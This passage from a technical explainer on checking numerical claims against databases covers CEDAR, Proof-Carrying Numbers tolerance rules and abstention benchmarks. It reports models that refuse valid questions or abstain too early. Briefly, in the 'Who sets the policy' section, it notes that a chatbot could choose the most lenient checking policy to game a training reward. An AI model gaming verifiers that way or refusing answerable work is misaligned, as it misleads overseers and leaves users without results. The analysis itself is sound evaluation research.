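To check the translation, CEDAR then runs the query and calls it plausible if the result has the same order of magnitude as the claimed value. Jayasekara and Trummer base this test on earlier research which found that wrong numbers in text tend to be fairly close to the right ones. If the query is plausible, CEDAR rounds the result, compares it with the claim and gives a verdict. Otherwise it tries again or moves to a stronger method.

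The test works well when a query returns the wrong kind of quantity. In the CEDAR demonstration, the first query for the weather claim just counted the respondents aged 60 and over. There were several hundred of them, so the count would be far from 29.

The test is much weaker for choosing between two percentages. The paper doesn't define "order of magnitude" precisely, but suppose it means the same number of digits before the decimal point. In the made-up survey, the test would reject 7.2% and accept 36%, though both come from wrong queries. It could also reject a correct query. If an article gives a company's revenue as $4.6 billion when the table has $4.6 million, the correct query fails the test, and CEDAR goes on to its more expensive methods. It eventually marks the claim as incorrect because no query matched, so the verdict is right but costs more than it should.

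### Choosing the order of methods

CEDAR tries cheap methods before expensive ones. To choose the sequence, it measures the cost and success rate of each method on labelled samples. If C₁ is the cost of the first method and A₁ its chance of success, and so on for the others, then:

Expected cost = C₁ + (1 − A₁)C₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)C₃ + …

Chance of success = 1 − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)(1 − A₃)…

For example, suppose a single call to a small model costs 1 cent and succeeds 60% of the time, one to a larger model costs 3 cents and succeeds 70% of the time, and an agent costs 20 cents and succeeds 85% of the time. Trying them in that order until one succeeds has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 20, or 4.6 cents. The chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 98.2%. The opposite order gives the same chance of success but costs about 20.5 cents. By the cost formula,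 the cheapest order ranks methods by cost divided by success rate, from lowest to highest.

These formulas assume that the methods fail independently, which is unlikely because an ambiguous sentence is hard for every model. Suppose all three methods in the example always fail on the same 10% of claims, while each method's average success rate stays the same. The chance of success then falls from 98.2% to 89.6%, and the cost rises to about 5.5 cents because more claims reach the agent.

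There is good evidence that different language models fail on the same questions. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write queries for tables from Statistics Netherlands. On 45 of 307 English questions, all four chose wrong filters, such as the wrong region or type of school. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would predict at most about 11 such questions. In Dutch, all four failed on 79 of 294 questions. Some of these questions may be ambiguous, but switching to another model wouldn't resolve an ambiguity either.

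Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge that repeating one method helps less than the formula implies, so among the sequences that meet the user's accuracy target, CEDAR prefers those with the largest number of different methods. On a retry, it also increases the randomness of the model's output, but if the model misinterpreted the claim, the new SQL may contain the same error.

The formulas' second assumption, that CEDAR detects every failure and can try again, probably matters more. In practice, CEDAR stops searching when a wrong query passes the plausibility test. If half of each method's failures look plausible, the chance of success in the example drops to about 77%, even if the methods are fully independent. The expected cost also drops, to 2.2 cents, so a low cost may mean that the checker is stopping too early.

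### Results

Jayasekara and Trummer tested CEDAR on all 392 claims from AggChecker's test articles and on 100 numerical claims from TabFact, a collection of statements about Wikipedia tables. They measured how well it found wrong claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims the checker flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

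| System | F1 on AggChecker's claims | F1 on the TabFact sample |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 71.7% | 86.6% |
| AggChecker | 47.9% | 40.9% |
| TAPEX, a model trained on tables | 0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with one SQL prompt | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 with another SQL prompt | 24% | 57.4% |

TAPEX turns the whole table into text, which works for small Wikipedia tables but not for the larger ones behind news articles. The 24% for the simple prompts is only slightly better than the score for flagging every claim. Jo and colleagues found that about 12% of these claims were wrong, so a program that flagged all of them would score about 21%.

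CEDAR's lead is partly due to better models, since it could call GPT-4o and GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5. Its results are also modest for a tool that people might use unsupervised. With the accuracy target set to 99%, it found 89.6% of the errors among AggChecker's claims, but only 59.7% of the claims it flagged were wrong. This suggests that the target is useful for trading cost against quality but does not guarantee that accuracy.

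The AggChecker run cost $18.12, or 4.6 cents per claim, and the TabFact run cost $1.46, or 1.5 cents per claim. The difference makes sense because the TabFact queries are simpler, with an average of 0.09 subqueries (queries inside other queries), compared with 0.54 for AggChecker's claims. In another test, the researchers split some of AggChecker's tables into several smaller ones, so queries had to join them. The F1 score stayed at 100% on this subset, but the cost rose from $1.20 to $3.70.

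Another test checked whether CEDAR could handle different units, such as a claim in miles and a table in kilometres. On 20 claims from eight Wikipedia articles, its F1 score was 94.7% when the units matched and 88.9% when they didn't. One extra error would cause a drop of about that size, so the test shows that conversion often works but can't establish how often it fails.

### Newer systems

All of CEDAR's models are old by late 2026. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a checker built around GPT-5, which directs three helper models. One surveys the available databases, one answers questions about their columns, and one writes and runs SQL. The helpers can explore databases they have no prior information about.

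Thucy reached 94.3% accuracy on about 2,000 TabFact claims, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system compared. This result is not directly comparable with CEDAR's F1 score, which is a different measure calculated on a much smaller sample. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as its helpers, Thucy still scored 93.7%. Checking a claim cost about 5 cents on TabFact and about 20 cents in a messier real case. TabFact tables are small enough for a model to read whole, unlike the databases behind the claims in *ClaimDB* (2026).

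Recent models do less well on official statistics. Lageweg and colleagues scored each query from 0 to 1 on how closely the data it selected matched the right data. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four models, averaged 0.87 in English when it received the right tables and 0.62 when a search program had to find them. Even with the tables provided, it selected exactly the right data for about 70% of questions across the two languages. Of all the models' working queries that selected the right data, only 76% also returned exactly the right numbers. The rest presumably had mistakes in the calculation or in filters such as a range of years.

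When the models had to work from search results, their average score was 0.71 for questions about averages and 0.66 for simple lookups, but only 0.42 for proportions. Even with the right tables, they averaged only 0.63 for proportions. Claims about proportions, like the one about weather forecasts, are therefore among the harder ones to check.

The benchmark's accuracy of about 10% greatly understates what the models can do. The expected answers often included label columns that the questions hadn't asked for, so many queries that returned exactly the right figures counted as failures. The models also had to write each query in one go. An agent that could run its query and inspect the result would probably do better, at least at noticing errors and empty results.

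Writing correct queries is easier for a system that chooses what to write about. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a program that writes research reports from databases and attaches the SQL behind its figures. One of its developers checked 50 of these figures by hand. The query was right for 94% and uncertain for the other 6%, but only 86% of the figures correctly reflected the query's result. A good step for comparing figures with query results would have caught most of the errors. A verifier for other people's text can't avoid claims that are hard to translate into queries, so its queries will probably be wrong more often than DataSTORM's.

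Other researchers have the language model write less of the SQL. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) describes a checker for OECD data that runs several simple queries and combines the results with ordinary program code, to avoid the very complicated SQL that models can produce for simple claims. Checking a ranking, for instance, takes only a query for each country's value and an already tested sorting routine.

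*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to data that includes free text, such as restaurant reviews. A language model turns a claim like "most reviews are positive" into a query, and further model calls judge whether individual reviews are positive. The program stops once the answer is settled, for example when it has found 501 positive reviews in a set of 1,000. This and other savings cut the cost to about a third, with an F1 score of 0.94 on a test of only 32 claims.

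### Using the claimed value to judge the query

CEDAR and AggChecker both use the claimed number to judge whether they have found the right query, and then use the query to judge the number. This is circular, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Suppose 90% of claims are right, a translator writes the right query 70% of the time, and a wrong query returns the claimed number by chance 5% of the time. The right query matches a right claim in 63% of all cases, and a wrong query matches by chance in another 1.5%. When the numbers agree, the query is therefore right about 98% of the time.

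A match between a query's result and the claimed number is, on average, strong evidence that the query is right. If the claim is wrong, however, the right query returns a different number, so any match must come from a wrong query. Matches are therefore misleading for the claims that a checker is supposed to catch.

AggChecker's results show the effect of favouring queries that return the claimed number. When it ranked queries by keywords alone, it flagged 93.8% of the wrong claims, but only 13.3% of its flags were justified. When it also favoured queries that returned the claimed number, 32.7% of its flags were justified, but it caught only 70.8% of the wrong claims. Its F1 score rose from 23.3% to 44.7%. The second method might suit an editor who is tired of false alarms, but it would be a bad choice for someone who uses the verdicts as a training reward, because it raised the false acceptance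 rate from 6.2% to 29.2%.

Retrying a query raises the chance of an accidental match, just as trying several data series does. If each wrong query has a 5% chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is about 18.5% after four tries and 40% after ten. These figures hold only if the tries are independent, and a model that keeps writing nearly the same query will get fewer accidental matches. The 5% also depends on the number being checked, since many more wrong queries will return 2 than 12,792,492.

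CEDAR limits the risk somewhat because its main loop doesn't retry when a plausible result disagrees with the claim. The agent is more exposed because it can try one query after another and find out when one returns the claimed value. AggChecker is the most exposed because it tries so many queries, although it also considers how well each query fits the text.

A case from Thucy shows how much freedom a verifier can have in interpreting a claim. News outlets reported that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Thucy received the claim unmasked, took "downtown" to mean a few central neighbourhoods, and called the claim inaccurate. It didn't notice that about half of the entries in the neighbourhood column were blank. Theologitis and Suciu then defined downtown as a circle around the central library, and found that crime had risen by 23% within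 0.5 kilometres but fallen by 22% within 0.7 kilometres.

The researchers eventually found the original statement, which referred to the police department's M sector. Crime there had fallen 36%, from 105 incidents to 67, and Thucy now verified the claim. This correction was legitimate because the new definition of the area came from the source of the claim. If the researchers had kept adjusting the circle until it gave 36%, they could have "verified" the figure whether or not it was true.

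As with choosing a data series, it is safer to settle on the query before looking at the claimed number, and to compare the query's result with that number only once. The verifier could still retry after an error message or an empty result, since neither depends on the claimed number. If a user or a document later provides a better definition, the verifier can start again and record both attempts. This approach would probably cause more false alarms than CEDAR's method but let fewer wrong claims through.

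Some checks on a query don't need the claimed number. Lageweg and colleagues' test software uses the unit of each column to reject meaningless calculations, such as adding percentages or combining a weight with a sum of money. A similar rule would reject an unweighted average of two regional unemployment rates.

*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) proposes having a language model translate the same request into SQL twice, once for speed and once for readability. A program then tries to prove, in the proof language Lean, that the two queries give the same answer on every possible database with the same columns as the real one. If it finds a database on which they differ, at least one query is wrong. This is stricter than running both queries on the real data, where two different queries can agree by chance.

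The program settled 28% of the 397 query pairs in one test set and 66% of the 64 in another. Both sets came from database research rather than from translating claims, so it is unclear how much the method would improve a number checker. The program also treats a table as a set of distinct rows, so its results for counts could be misleading if the table has duplicates. If both translations use the wrong region or year, as all four models did on many of the Dutch office's questions, the program can prove them equivalent and the verifier will still have the wrong number.

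## Comparing the claimed figure with the reference value

Once a verifier has a reference value, it needs a rule for how close the claimed figure must be. Requiring an exact match is usually too strict because writers round. For example, the World Bank's database stores the Philippines' growth rate for 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, which a writer would normally round. But any allowance for rounding can also cause the verifier to accept a wrong number, so the rule needs as much thought as the query.

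### The rules in Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, which Aivin Solatorio of the World Bank proposed in September 2025, gives formulas for a choice of comparison policies. When a chatbot requests data, it receives a record for each figure with an identifier, the measured quantity, the entity, the period, the reference value, the unit and details such as the dataset version. The chatbot must wrap every number it takes from the data in a tag with the record's identifier (0328 in the Philippine example). The program that displays the answer then looks up the record and compares the tagged number with the reference value.

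In the table, c is the claimed figure after conversion to the record's unit, and r is the reference value.

| Rule | When c matches r | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | c = r | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | round(c) = round(r), both to d decimals | 5.69 for 5.7, with d = 1 |
| Alias | c × s = r for an approved scale factor s | 4.6 for 4,600, with s = 1,000 |
| Tolerance | c is close enough to r, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7 |

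The tolerance rule accepts a claimed figure c if |c − r| ≤ max(δ, ρ|r|), where r is the reference value, δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a share of r. If δ is 0.1 percentage points and ρ is 2%, a claim checked against a reference value of 5.7% growth can be off by up to 0.114 percentage points. A policy lists the allowed rules, and a number passes if it meets any one of them.

A tagged number that passes is "verified" and gets a check mark, while one that fails is "flagged" and gets a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears with no mark. Only the display program adds these marks, so a chatbot can't verify a number by typing a check mark into its answer.

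The formulas treat scale and rounding separately, so they handle ordinary prose poorly. Suppose a company's revenue is $4,612,300,000 and the chatbot writes "$4.6 billion". The two figures aren't equal, and neither rounding to any number of decimals nor applying a scale factor makes them match. The claim can pass only if the chatbot adds "about", which allows the tolerance rule to apply. A builder can fix this by rounding to the precision used in the text, here the nearest $100 million.

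### Rounding one figure or both

Suppose the policy allows rounding to the nearest whole number, as in one of Solatorio's examples. The official growth rate of 5.7% rounds to 6%, so a chatbot that writes 6% passes, which seems fair. But the rule also rounds the claimed figure, so anything from 5.5% to just under 6.5% passes. If the chatbot writes 6.4%, the reader sees a check mark next to a growth rate that is 0.7 percentage points too high.

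Jayasekara and Trummer's CEDAR rounds only the reference value, to the precision of the claim. If the stored value is 5.69201612823412, CEDAR compares a claim of 6.4 with 5.7, because the claim has one decimal, and rejects it. A claim of 6 has no decimals, so CEDAR compares it with 6 and accepts it. The next table applies the rules to the same stored value.

| Displayed figure | Exact match | Both rounded to one decimal | Both rounded to zero decimals | CEDAR's rule |
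|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 5.7 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 5.74 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 6.0 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 6.4 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

CEDAR's verdicts are probably those a careful editor would give. It rejects 6.0 because the extra zero implies that growth was between 5.95% and 6.05%. To apply this rule, a program has to count the decimals in the text, since converting "6.0" to a number can drop the zero. It also needs the reference value at full precision. If the verifier had saved only the published 5.7, it would compare 5.69 with 5.70 and reject a correct figure.

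Rounding both figures also gives odd results near rounding boundaries. At zero decimals, 5.51 and 6.49 match even though they differ by 0.98, while 5.48 and 5.52, which differ by only 0.04, don't match.

CEDAR's rule needs a convention for whole numbers that end in zeros. If a town has 1,187 residents, "1,200 residents" is a fair description, but a program that counts only decimal places will reject it. Treating the final zeros as rounding makes sense for most populations but would be a mistake for a tax threshold of $15,000, where a reader needs the exact amount.

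If "about" is checked with a 5% tolerance, "about 6%" fails for the Philippines, because 6 is 0.31 points from the reference value and the margin is 0.28. A plain "6%" passes under CEDAR's rule. Adding "about" shouldn't make a claim more likely to fail, so a policy with a tolerance rule should still accept correct rounding. "More than" and "nearly" need their own rules because they give a direction. A symmetric tolerance would accept "more than 5.7%" for a reference value of 5.692%, although the claim is false.

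### What the check mark guarantees

Solatorio proves that PCN is sound, meaning that a number gets a check mark only if it matches one of the retrieved records under the policy. PCN also fails closed, so a number gets no check mark if it has no tag, if its tag names a record that doesn't exist, or if the comparison fails. These results follow almost directly from the design, but they are useful because a chatbot's fluency or confidence has no effect on the marks.

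Another result, monotonicity, is that loosening the policy never removes a check mark, provided the looser policy accepts everything the stricter one does. Rounding to fewer decimals looks looser but doesn't always meet that condition. If the reference value is 5.48 and the chatbot writes 5.52, the two match when rounded to one decimal but not when rounded to a whole number.

None of these results guarantees that the chatbot tagged the number with the right record. The four rules compare values and units, but they don't check whether the sentence and the record refer to the same country, year and measured quantity. If a chatbot writes that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024 and tags the figure with the Philippine record, the number can still get a check mark.

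The rest of the sentence can be wrong too. In Solatorio's demonstration, the chatbot wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although the record didn't describe the figure as a projection. Under a policy that allowed rounding, the sentence would have appeared with a check mark.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *NumTrace* that current models often attach a correctly copied number to the wrong thing. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about US company filings. For each number in the answers, they checked separately whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source and whether the number referred to what the answer claimed. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive, a video game company. The 256 came from a real filing, but it was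 the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645.

Between 95% and 99% of each model's scored numbers passed the first check, but 5.3% of GPT's numbers, 6.2% of Claude's and 14.9% of DeepSeek's passed it and failed the second. These made up 68% to 82% of the numbers that failed any check. This broad category includes scale errors and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Excluding cases where the only fault was that a correctly computed result differed from the reference value lowers the range to 54% to 72%. A financial analyst's review suggests that the automatic scorer was wrong about roughly a fifth of the failures on the second check and about 5% of the passes.

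A verifier that finds the reference value independently would catch most of these errors. Of the 374 errors with a numerical reference value, 337 differed from that value. The other 37 matched it by coincidence, and most of these were figures for executives' deferred pay that referred to the wrong period. This is a strong reason to treat the chatbot's tag as a hint about where to look, and to check the entity, measured quantity and period against the sentence.

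Solatorio doesn't report any tests of how many errors PCN catches or how many correct numbers it wrongly flags, and mentions only early experiments in which models added the tags with "reasonable recall". The World Bank has since released code in the *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository and made PCN an optional feature of its *Data AI Chatbot*, but gives no error rates for either. PCN also covers only numbers that appear in a record, so it can't yet verify a ratio or total that the chatbot has calculated.

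### Small values and percentages

A relative tolerance works well for revenues and populations but badly for values near zero. With a tolerance of 5%, a claim can be off by 0.285 percentage points if the reference value is 5.7% growth, but by only 0.005 points if it is 0.1%. A claim of 0.11% would then fail, even though it rounds to 0.1% and statistical offices usually publish growth to one decimal. If the reference value is exactly zero, only a claim of zero passes. If it is 200% inflation, a claim can be off by 10 points and still pass.

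PCN's tolerance rule avoids the problem near zero by using the larger of a fixed and a relative margin. *FormaFin* (2026), which checks financial analyses of debt clauses, instead allows an error in a company's debt capacity of up to 0.5% of the company's current debt, so the margin doesn't shrink to nothing when the capacity is close to zero. It has different rules for other types of answer, such as a margin of 0.5 points for a "cushion" and an exact match for "none".

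A fixed margin can also be far too wide. In two of its test sets, *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled answers as correct if they fell within 1% or one unit of the reference value. If "one unit" means a difference of 1, any answer from 4.7% to 6.7% would count as correct for a growth rate of 5.7%, and any answer from −0.75 to 1.25 for a ratio of 0.25. The same margin is harmless for revenue in millions of dollars, so the margin should depend on what the number measures.

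"Percent" can be ambiguous in the tolerance policy. A tolerance of 5% around 5.7% growth runs from about 5.4% to 6.0% if it is relative, but from 0.7% to 10.7% if it is read as percentage points. The same confusion is common in claims. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%. "Unemployment rose by 1%" would strictly mean a rise to 4.04%. The writer probably meant one point, but a verifier that accepts either reading will let more wrong claims pass. It would be better to contradict the claim and tell the reader that the unit is the likely problem.

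### Units, scale and signs

Scale errors are so large that any comparison should catch them, but rules that allow differences in scale can let them through. As written, PCN's alias rule doesn't require the word "thousand" to appear in the text. If 1,000 is an approved factor, "$4.6 million" is accepted as a match for a reference value of $4.6 billion. It is safer to read the scale from the text, convert both numbers to dollars and compare them without an alias rule.

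The reference value can also have the wrong scale. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Claude misread a column of dollar amounts in JPMorgan Chase's pay disclosures as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million". A verifier that made the same mistake would support the claim.

The unit sometimes changes within a series. US investment managers reported the value of their holdings on Form 13F in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023, and have reported it in dollars since. A holding worth $5 million would appear as 5,000 in a report filed in November 2022 and as 5,000,000 in one filed in February 2023. A program that didn't convert the units would calculate a rise of 99,900%.

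Guan and colleagues check units separately from values. Their verifier rejects an answer in dollars if the question requires billions of dollars, and a result that the model multiplied by 100 if the question doesn't require a percentage. Separate checks let the verifier report "wrong unit", which is easier to act on than "contradicted" alone.

Signs need similar care, because a decline can appear as "fell by 6" in the text and as −6 in the data. Guan and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked how Citibank's pension expense responds to lower interest rates. The model correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but then reported an increase of $6 million. A verifier that compared only the digits would accept this answer. Among 350 claims about changes, all of which had passed a check of their digits, Zhu and colleagues found 20 that gave the wrong direction.

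### When the source is rounded too

Rounding in the source limits what any policy can achieve. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of financial statement checking, gives the example of a $100 million item with a 0.5% error. That $0.5 million error is hard to distinguish from rounding if the statement reports whole millions.

The uncertainty grows when the verifier calculates with rounded figures. Suppose a company's revenue rose from $4.1 billion to $4.6 billion, both rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion. These figures give growth of 12.2%. But the true figures could be as far apart as 4.05 and 4.65 or as close as 4.15 and 4.55, so growth could be from 9.6% to 14.8%. A verifier that treats 12.2% as exact would contradict a claim of 11% that may well be right. It should calculate the whole range and contradict only claims outside it.

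### Who sets the policy

In PCN, the tag around a number can name the policy used to check it. Since the chatbot writes the tag, it could choose the most lenient policy for every number, and a model might learn to do so if the verdicts served as a training reward. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* describes a safer arrangement, in which the policy comes with the data.

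Solatorio suggests that data publishers could set these policies, for example by requiring exact matches for drug doses and allowing one decimal for economic growth. Publishers know how precise their figures are, but not how readers will use them. A reasonable compromise is to have the publisher set the loosest acceptable policy and let the application's developer tighten it if necessary. The display program should ignore any request from the chatbot for a looser policy. Publishers who fear blame for errors might still insist on exact matches, which would flag almost every growth rate in ordinary prose.

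### The cost of being strict or lenient

Solatorio writes that strict policies reduce coverage, meaning the share of numbers that get a check mark. Here, a verifier's coverage also includes the numbers it flags, so a strict policy raises the false rejection rate instead. For example, if 700 of 900 correct figures are rounded, an exact-match policy would flag all 700, for a false rejection rate of 78%. CEDAR's rule would pass them if the writer rounded correctly.

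A lenient tolerance accepts more wrong figures when they are close to the right ones. If errors were spread evenly between 20% too low and 20% too high, a 1% tolerance would accept 5% of the wrong figures and a 5% tolerance would accept 25%. Errors from choosing the wrong series can be quite small. Zhu and colleagues describe an answer that gave ExxonMobil's current debt as $4.892 billion instead of $4.955 billion because Claude had used only the long-term debt due within a year. The figure is 1.3% too low, so a 2% tolerance would accept it. If the verifier already allows for correct rounding, adding a general tolerance will lead it to accept few more correct claims, so there is little reason to apply one unless the text has a word like "about".

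Guan and colleagues' results show that a checker can reject many right answers when a claim has to pass every applicable check. Their main test had 357 financial answers, of which 190 were wrong. A language model acting as a judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers (63%) and rejected 12 of the 167 right ones (7%). FinVerify accepted only 21 of the wrong answers (11%), but it rejected 65 right ones (39%) and gave no verdict on another 33 (20%). Strictness explains only part of the difference, since FinVerify could consult filing tables that the judge didn't have.

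A strict check flags far fewer right answers when the right answer follows from a formula. With narrow margins, the checker in *FormaFin* caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the wrong answers from various models and flagged about 5% of the right ones. Where two models had translated a debt clause into provably equivalent formulas, it flagged at most 0.8% of the right answers.

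## Handling claims that the data cannot settle

Some claims have no reference value to compare with. For example, a database of Chicago crimes that doesn't record where victims live can't show whether crimes in one district disproportionately involve tourists. The right verdict on such a claim is "not enough information". Researchers use "abstention" to mean returning this verdict or otherwise declining to answer.

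Abstention is the hardest verdict to get right. A single number can justify "supported" or "contradicted", but justifying an abstention requires ruling out every table and column that might settle the claim. Most large databases also contain data that looks relevant but doesn't settle the claim, and a language model can easily write a query for that data instead of abstaining.

Missing data can look like a contradiction. Suppose a claim says that a region had 14 factory fires in 2025, but the table of fires ends in 2024. An SQL query that counts the matching rows returns 0, with no error message, and a verifier that compares 14 with 0 will mark the claim as contradicted. (A query for a sum or an average returns an empty value, which is easier to notice.) The verifier can avoid this mistake by first checking which years and regions the table covers.

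Incomplete data can still settle some claims. For example, a table covering only 12 years can refute the claim that unemployment is at its lowest in 20 years if any of those 12 years had lower unemployment. Otherwise, the claim remains unsettled.

### ClaimDB

*ClaimDB* is the most detailed test of abstention in checking claims against databases. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues at the University of Washington presented it at ACL 2026, a language technology conference. It has 53,368 claims about 80 real databases, on subjects from schools to football. The average claim comes with a database of 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens as text. A model can't read nearly that much at once, so a verifier has to query the data.

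The researchers started from about 11,000 questions in BIRD, an older collection that pairs each question with a human-written SQL query. They kept questions whose queries combined a lot of data, for example by averaging, ranking or joining at least three tables, and dropped those whose answers had more than ten rows. This left about 6,500. They ran the queries and gave each question and its answer to GPT-5, which wrote 12,855 of the final claims to agree with the answers and 16,529 to contradict them.

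For the other 23,984 claims, GPT-5 also received a list of the database's tables and columns and had to write statements that the data couldn't settle. The examples below come from a question about which Californian cities have the fewest pupils.

| Kind of unanswerable claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-schema: the database doesn't cover the concept | 12,644 | Most families in Hyampom homeschool their children |
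| Counterfactual: the claim describes an imagined situation | 5,786 | With a new school in 2020, Pinecrest would have left the bottom five |
| Subjective: the claim is a value judgment | 5,554 | Emigrant Gap is the most nurturing place to learn |

Three smaller models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI then reviewed every claim, and a single objection was enough to remove one. They removed about 14% of the claims. In a sample of 150 claims that people also reviewed, the models caught all the faulty ones, but there were only four.

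The public test set has about 1,000 claims, split equally between true, false and unanswerable. To make the test harder, the researchers chose out-of-schema and counterfactual claims that were close in meaning to the original question and answer. Each model could only run SQL queries, with a limit of 20 calls per claim.

Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, scored 82.7% with the database and 36.7% without it, so it wasn't relying on memory.

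GPT-5 mini supported only 75.4% of the true claims, a false rejection rate of about 25%. The database did not support 12.5% of the claims that the model marked as supported. The published percentages imply that the model supported between 6 and 16 of the 333 false claims, a false acceptance rate of 2% to 5%, and between 20 and 30 of the 333 unanswerable ones. A developer who tested it only on true and false claims would therefore have missed most of the claims it wrongly supported.

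Its contradictions were less reliable, and 28.7% were wrong. Most of the claims it wrongly contradicted were true, and the data could not settle the rest. In ordinary chatbot output, where most figures are right, an even larger share of contradictions would be false alarms.

The best models mostly went wrong with SQL queries that worked, as they did on the Dutch statistics. About 93% of GPT-5 mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ran and returned results, and the failed queries were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts. The best models averaged roughly four to eight calls per claim, and those that made more tended to do worse, perhaps because one careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens.

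### Models that rarely abstain and models that abstain too much

The models in ClaimDB had opposite biases. The last column of this table follows from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstained on unanswerable claims | Abstained on true and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 77.7% | about 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68.2% | about 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67.3% | about 1% |
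| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 86.9% | about 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 94.0% | about 57% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 41.6% | 95.2% | about 79% |

Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 nano abstain so often that they are nearly useless as checkers, despite their excellent results in the third column. GPT-4.1 nano marked only 16.5% of the true claims as supported. Gemini 3 Flash is newer and slightly more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gave a definite verdict on about a third of the unanswerable claims, compared with 13% for the older model. Gemini 2.5 Flash might therefore be the better choice for a checker whose users trust every verdict.

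ClaimDB is an imperfect guide to checking numbers, because its unanswerable claims differ from those a number checker usually meets. They include subjective and counterfactual claims, which a verifier can often recognise from the wording alone. A number checker is more likely to find the right column but no value for the year or country in the claim, as with the factory fires, and ClaimDB has no category for this. ClaimDB also gives the model the right database. A checker that has to find its own source will face more unanswerable claims, because the source it picks may not cover the subject.

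### Do newer models know when to abstain?

The models tested in ClaimDB date from 2024 and 2025, and the commercial ones are small, cheap versions. Current flagship models would presumably score higher, but related tests from 2026 suggest that abstention is still uneven.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,800 valid database questions with a flawed version, made, for example, by making the question ambiguous or removing a column it needed. One flawed question asked about "person with id 5" when the database had no single table of people, so a model might silently assume that it meant an actor. The same problem arises when a verifier turns a vague claim into a query.

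The researchers tested 16 models with three prompts. One only asked for SQL, one warned that the question might contain an error, and one said that it did, even when the question was valid. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of flawed questions in which the model noticed a flaw, and the second is the share of valid questions for which it wrote a query.

| Model | No warning | "May contain an error" | "Contains an error" |
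|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% / 98% | 67% / 97% | 85% / 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% / 100% | 72% / 96% | 93% / 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% / 100% | 71% / 100% | 92% / 94% |

The mild warning is worth using because it raised the share of flaws noticed by 18 to 43 percentage points for these three models, while causing them to refuse few or no valid questions. The stronger prompt made GPT-6.1 Sol refuse most valid questions, so a developer who uses stern instructions to reduce overconfidence may end up with a checker that settles very few claims.

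*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information, and that a model may recognise that information is missing but still give a definite answer.

The best late-2026 models can do well at both abstaining and answering, at least when the gap in the data is easy to see. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to answer questions about changes in land, such as forest loss, from satellite data. Twelve of the questions covered periods with too few clear images. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of 36 attempts at these questions, with three attempts per question. They abstained in fewer than 5% of their attempts at 73 answerable questions about what was on the ground.

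GPT-6 Astra abstained on all 36 attempts at unanswerable questions, but also on 39% of attempts at answerable ones. When it and two similar models abstained on questions that required a map, they had typically made only two or three tool calls and usually hadn't looked at an image. When they answered such questions, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. They seem to have given up too early on questions they could have answered.

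Gemini 3 Flash abstained on only five of the 36 unanswerable attempts. It had the same bias in *AgentAbstain* (2026), where it was correct in 91.7% of the cases that called for action but only 43.6% of those that called for abstention. The averages for all 17 models were 80.6% and 59.1%. Gemini 3 Flash was also reluctant to abstain in ClaimDB, so this looks like a fairly stable trait, and developers can test for it before choosing a model.

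### Gaps in the data and failures of the checker

A verdict of "not enough information" should mean that the source can't settle the claim, but often the verifier has failed. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these cases by tracing what happened to the evidence for 293 claims. They worked with text rather than tables and used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In one experiment, the model searched small collections containing little besides the evidence human annotators had picked out. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the model had received all the evidence it needed.

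In 15 of the 33 cases, the model abstained. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the program around it changed the verdict to "not enough information" because the reply broke one of the program's rules, such as the requirement that a "supported" verdict cite at least one passage the model had rated as supporting the claim.
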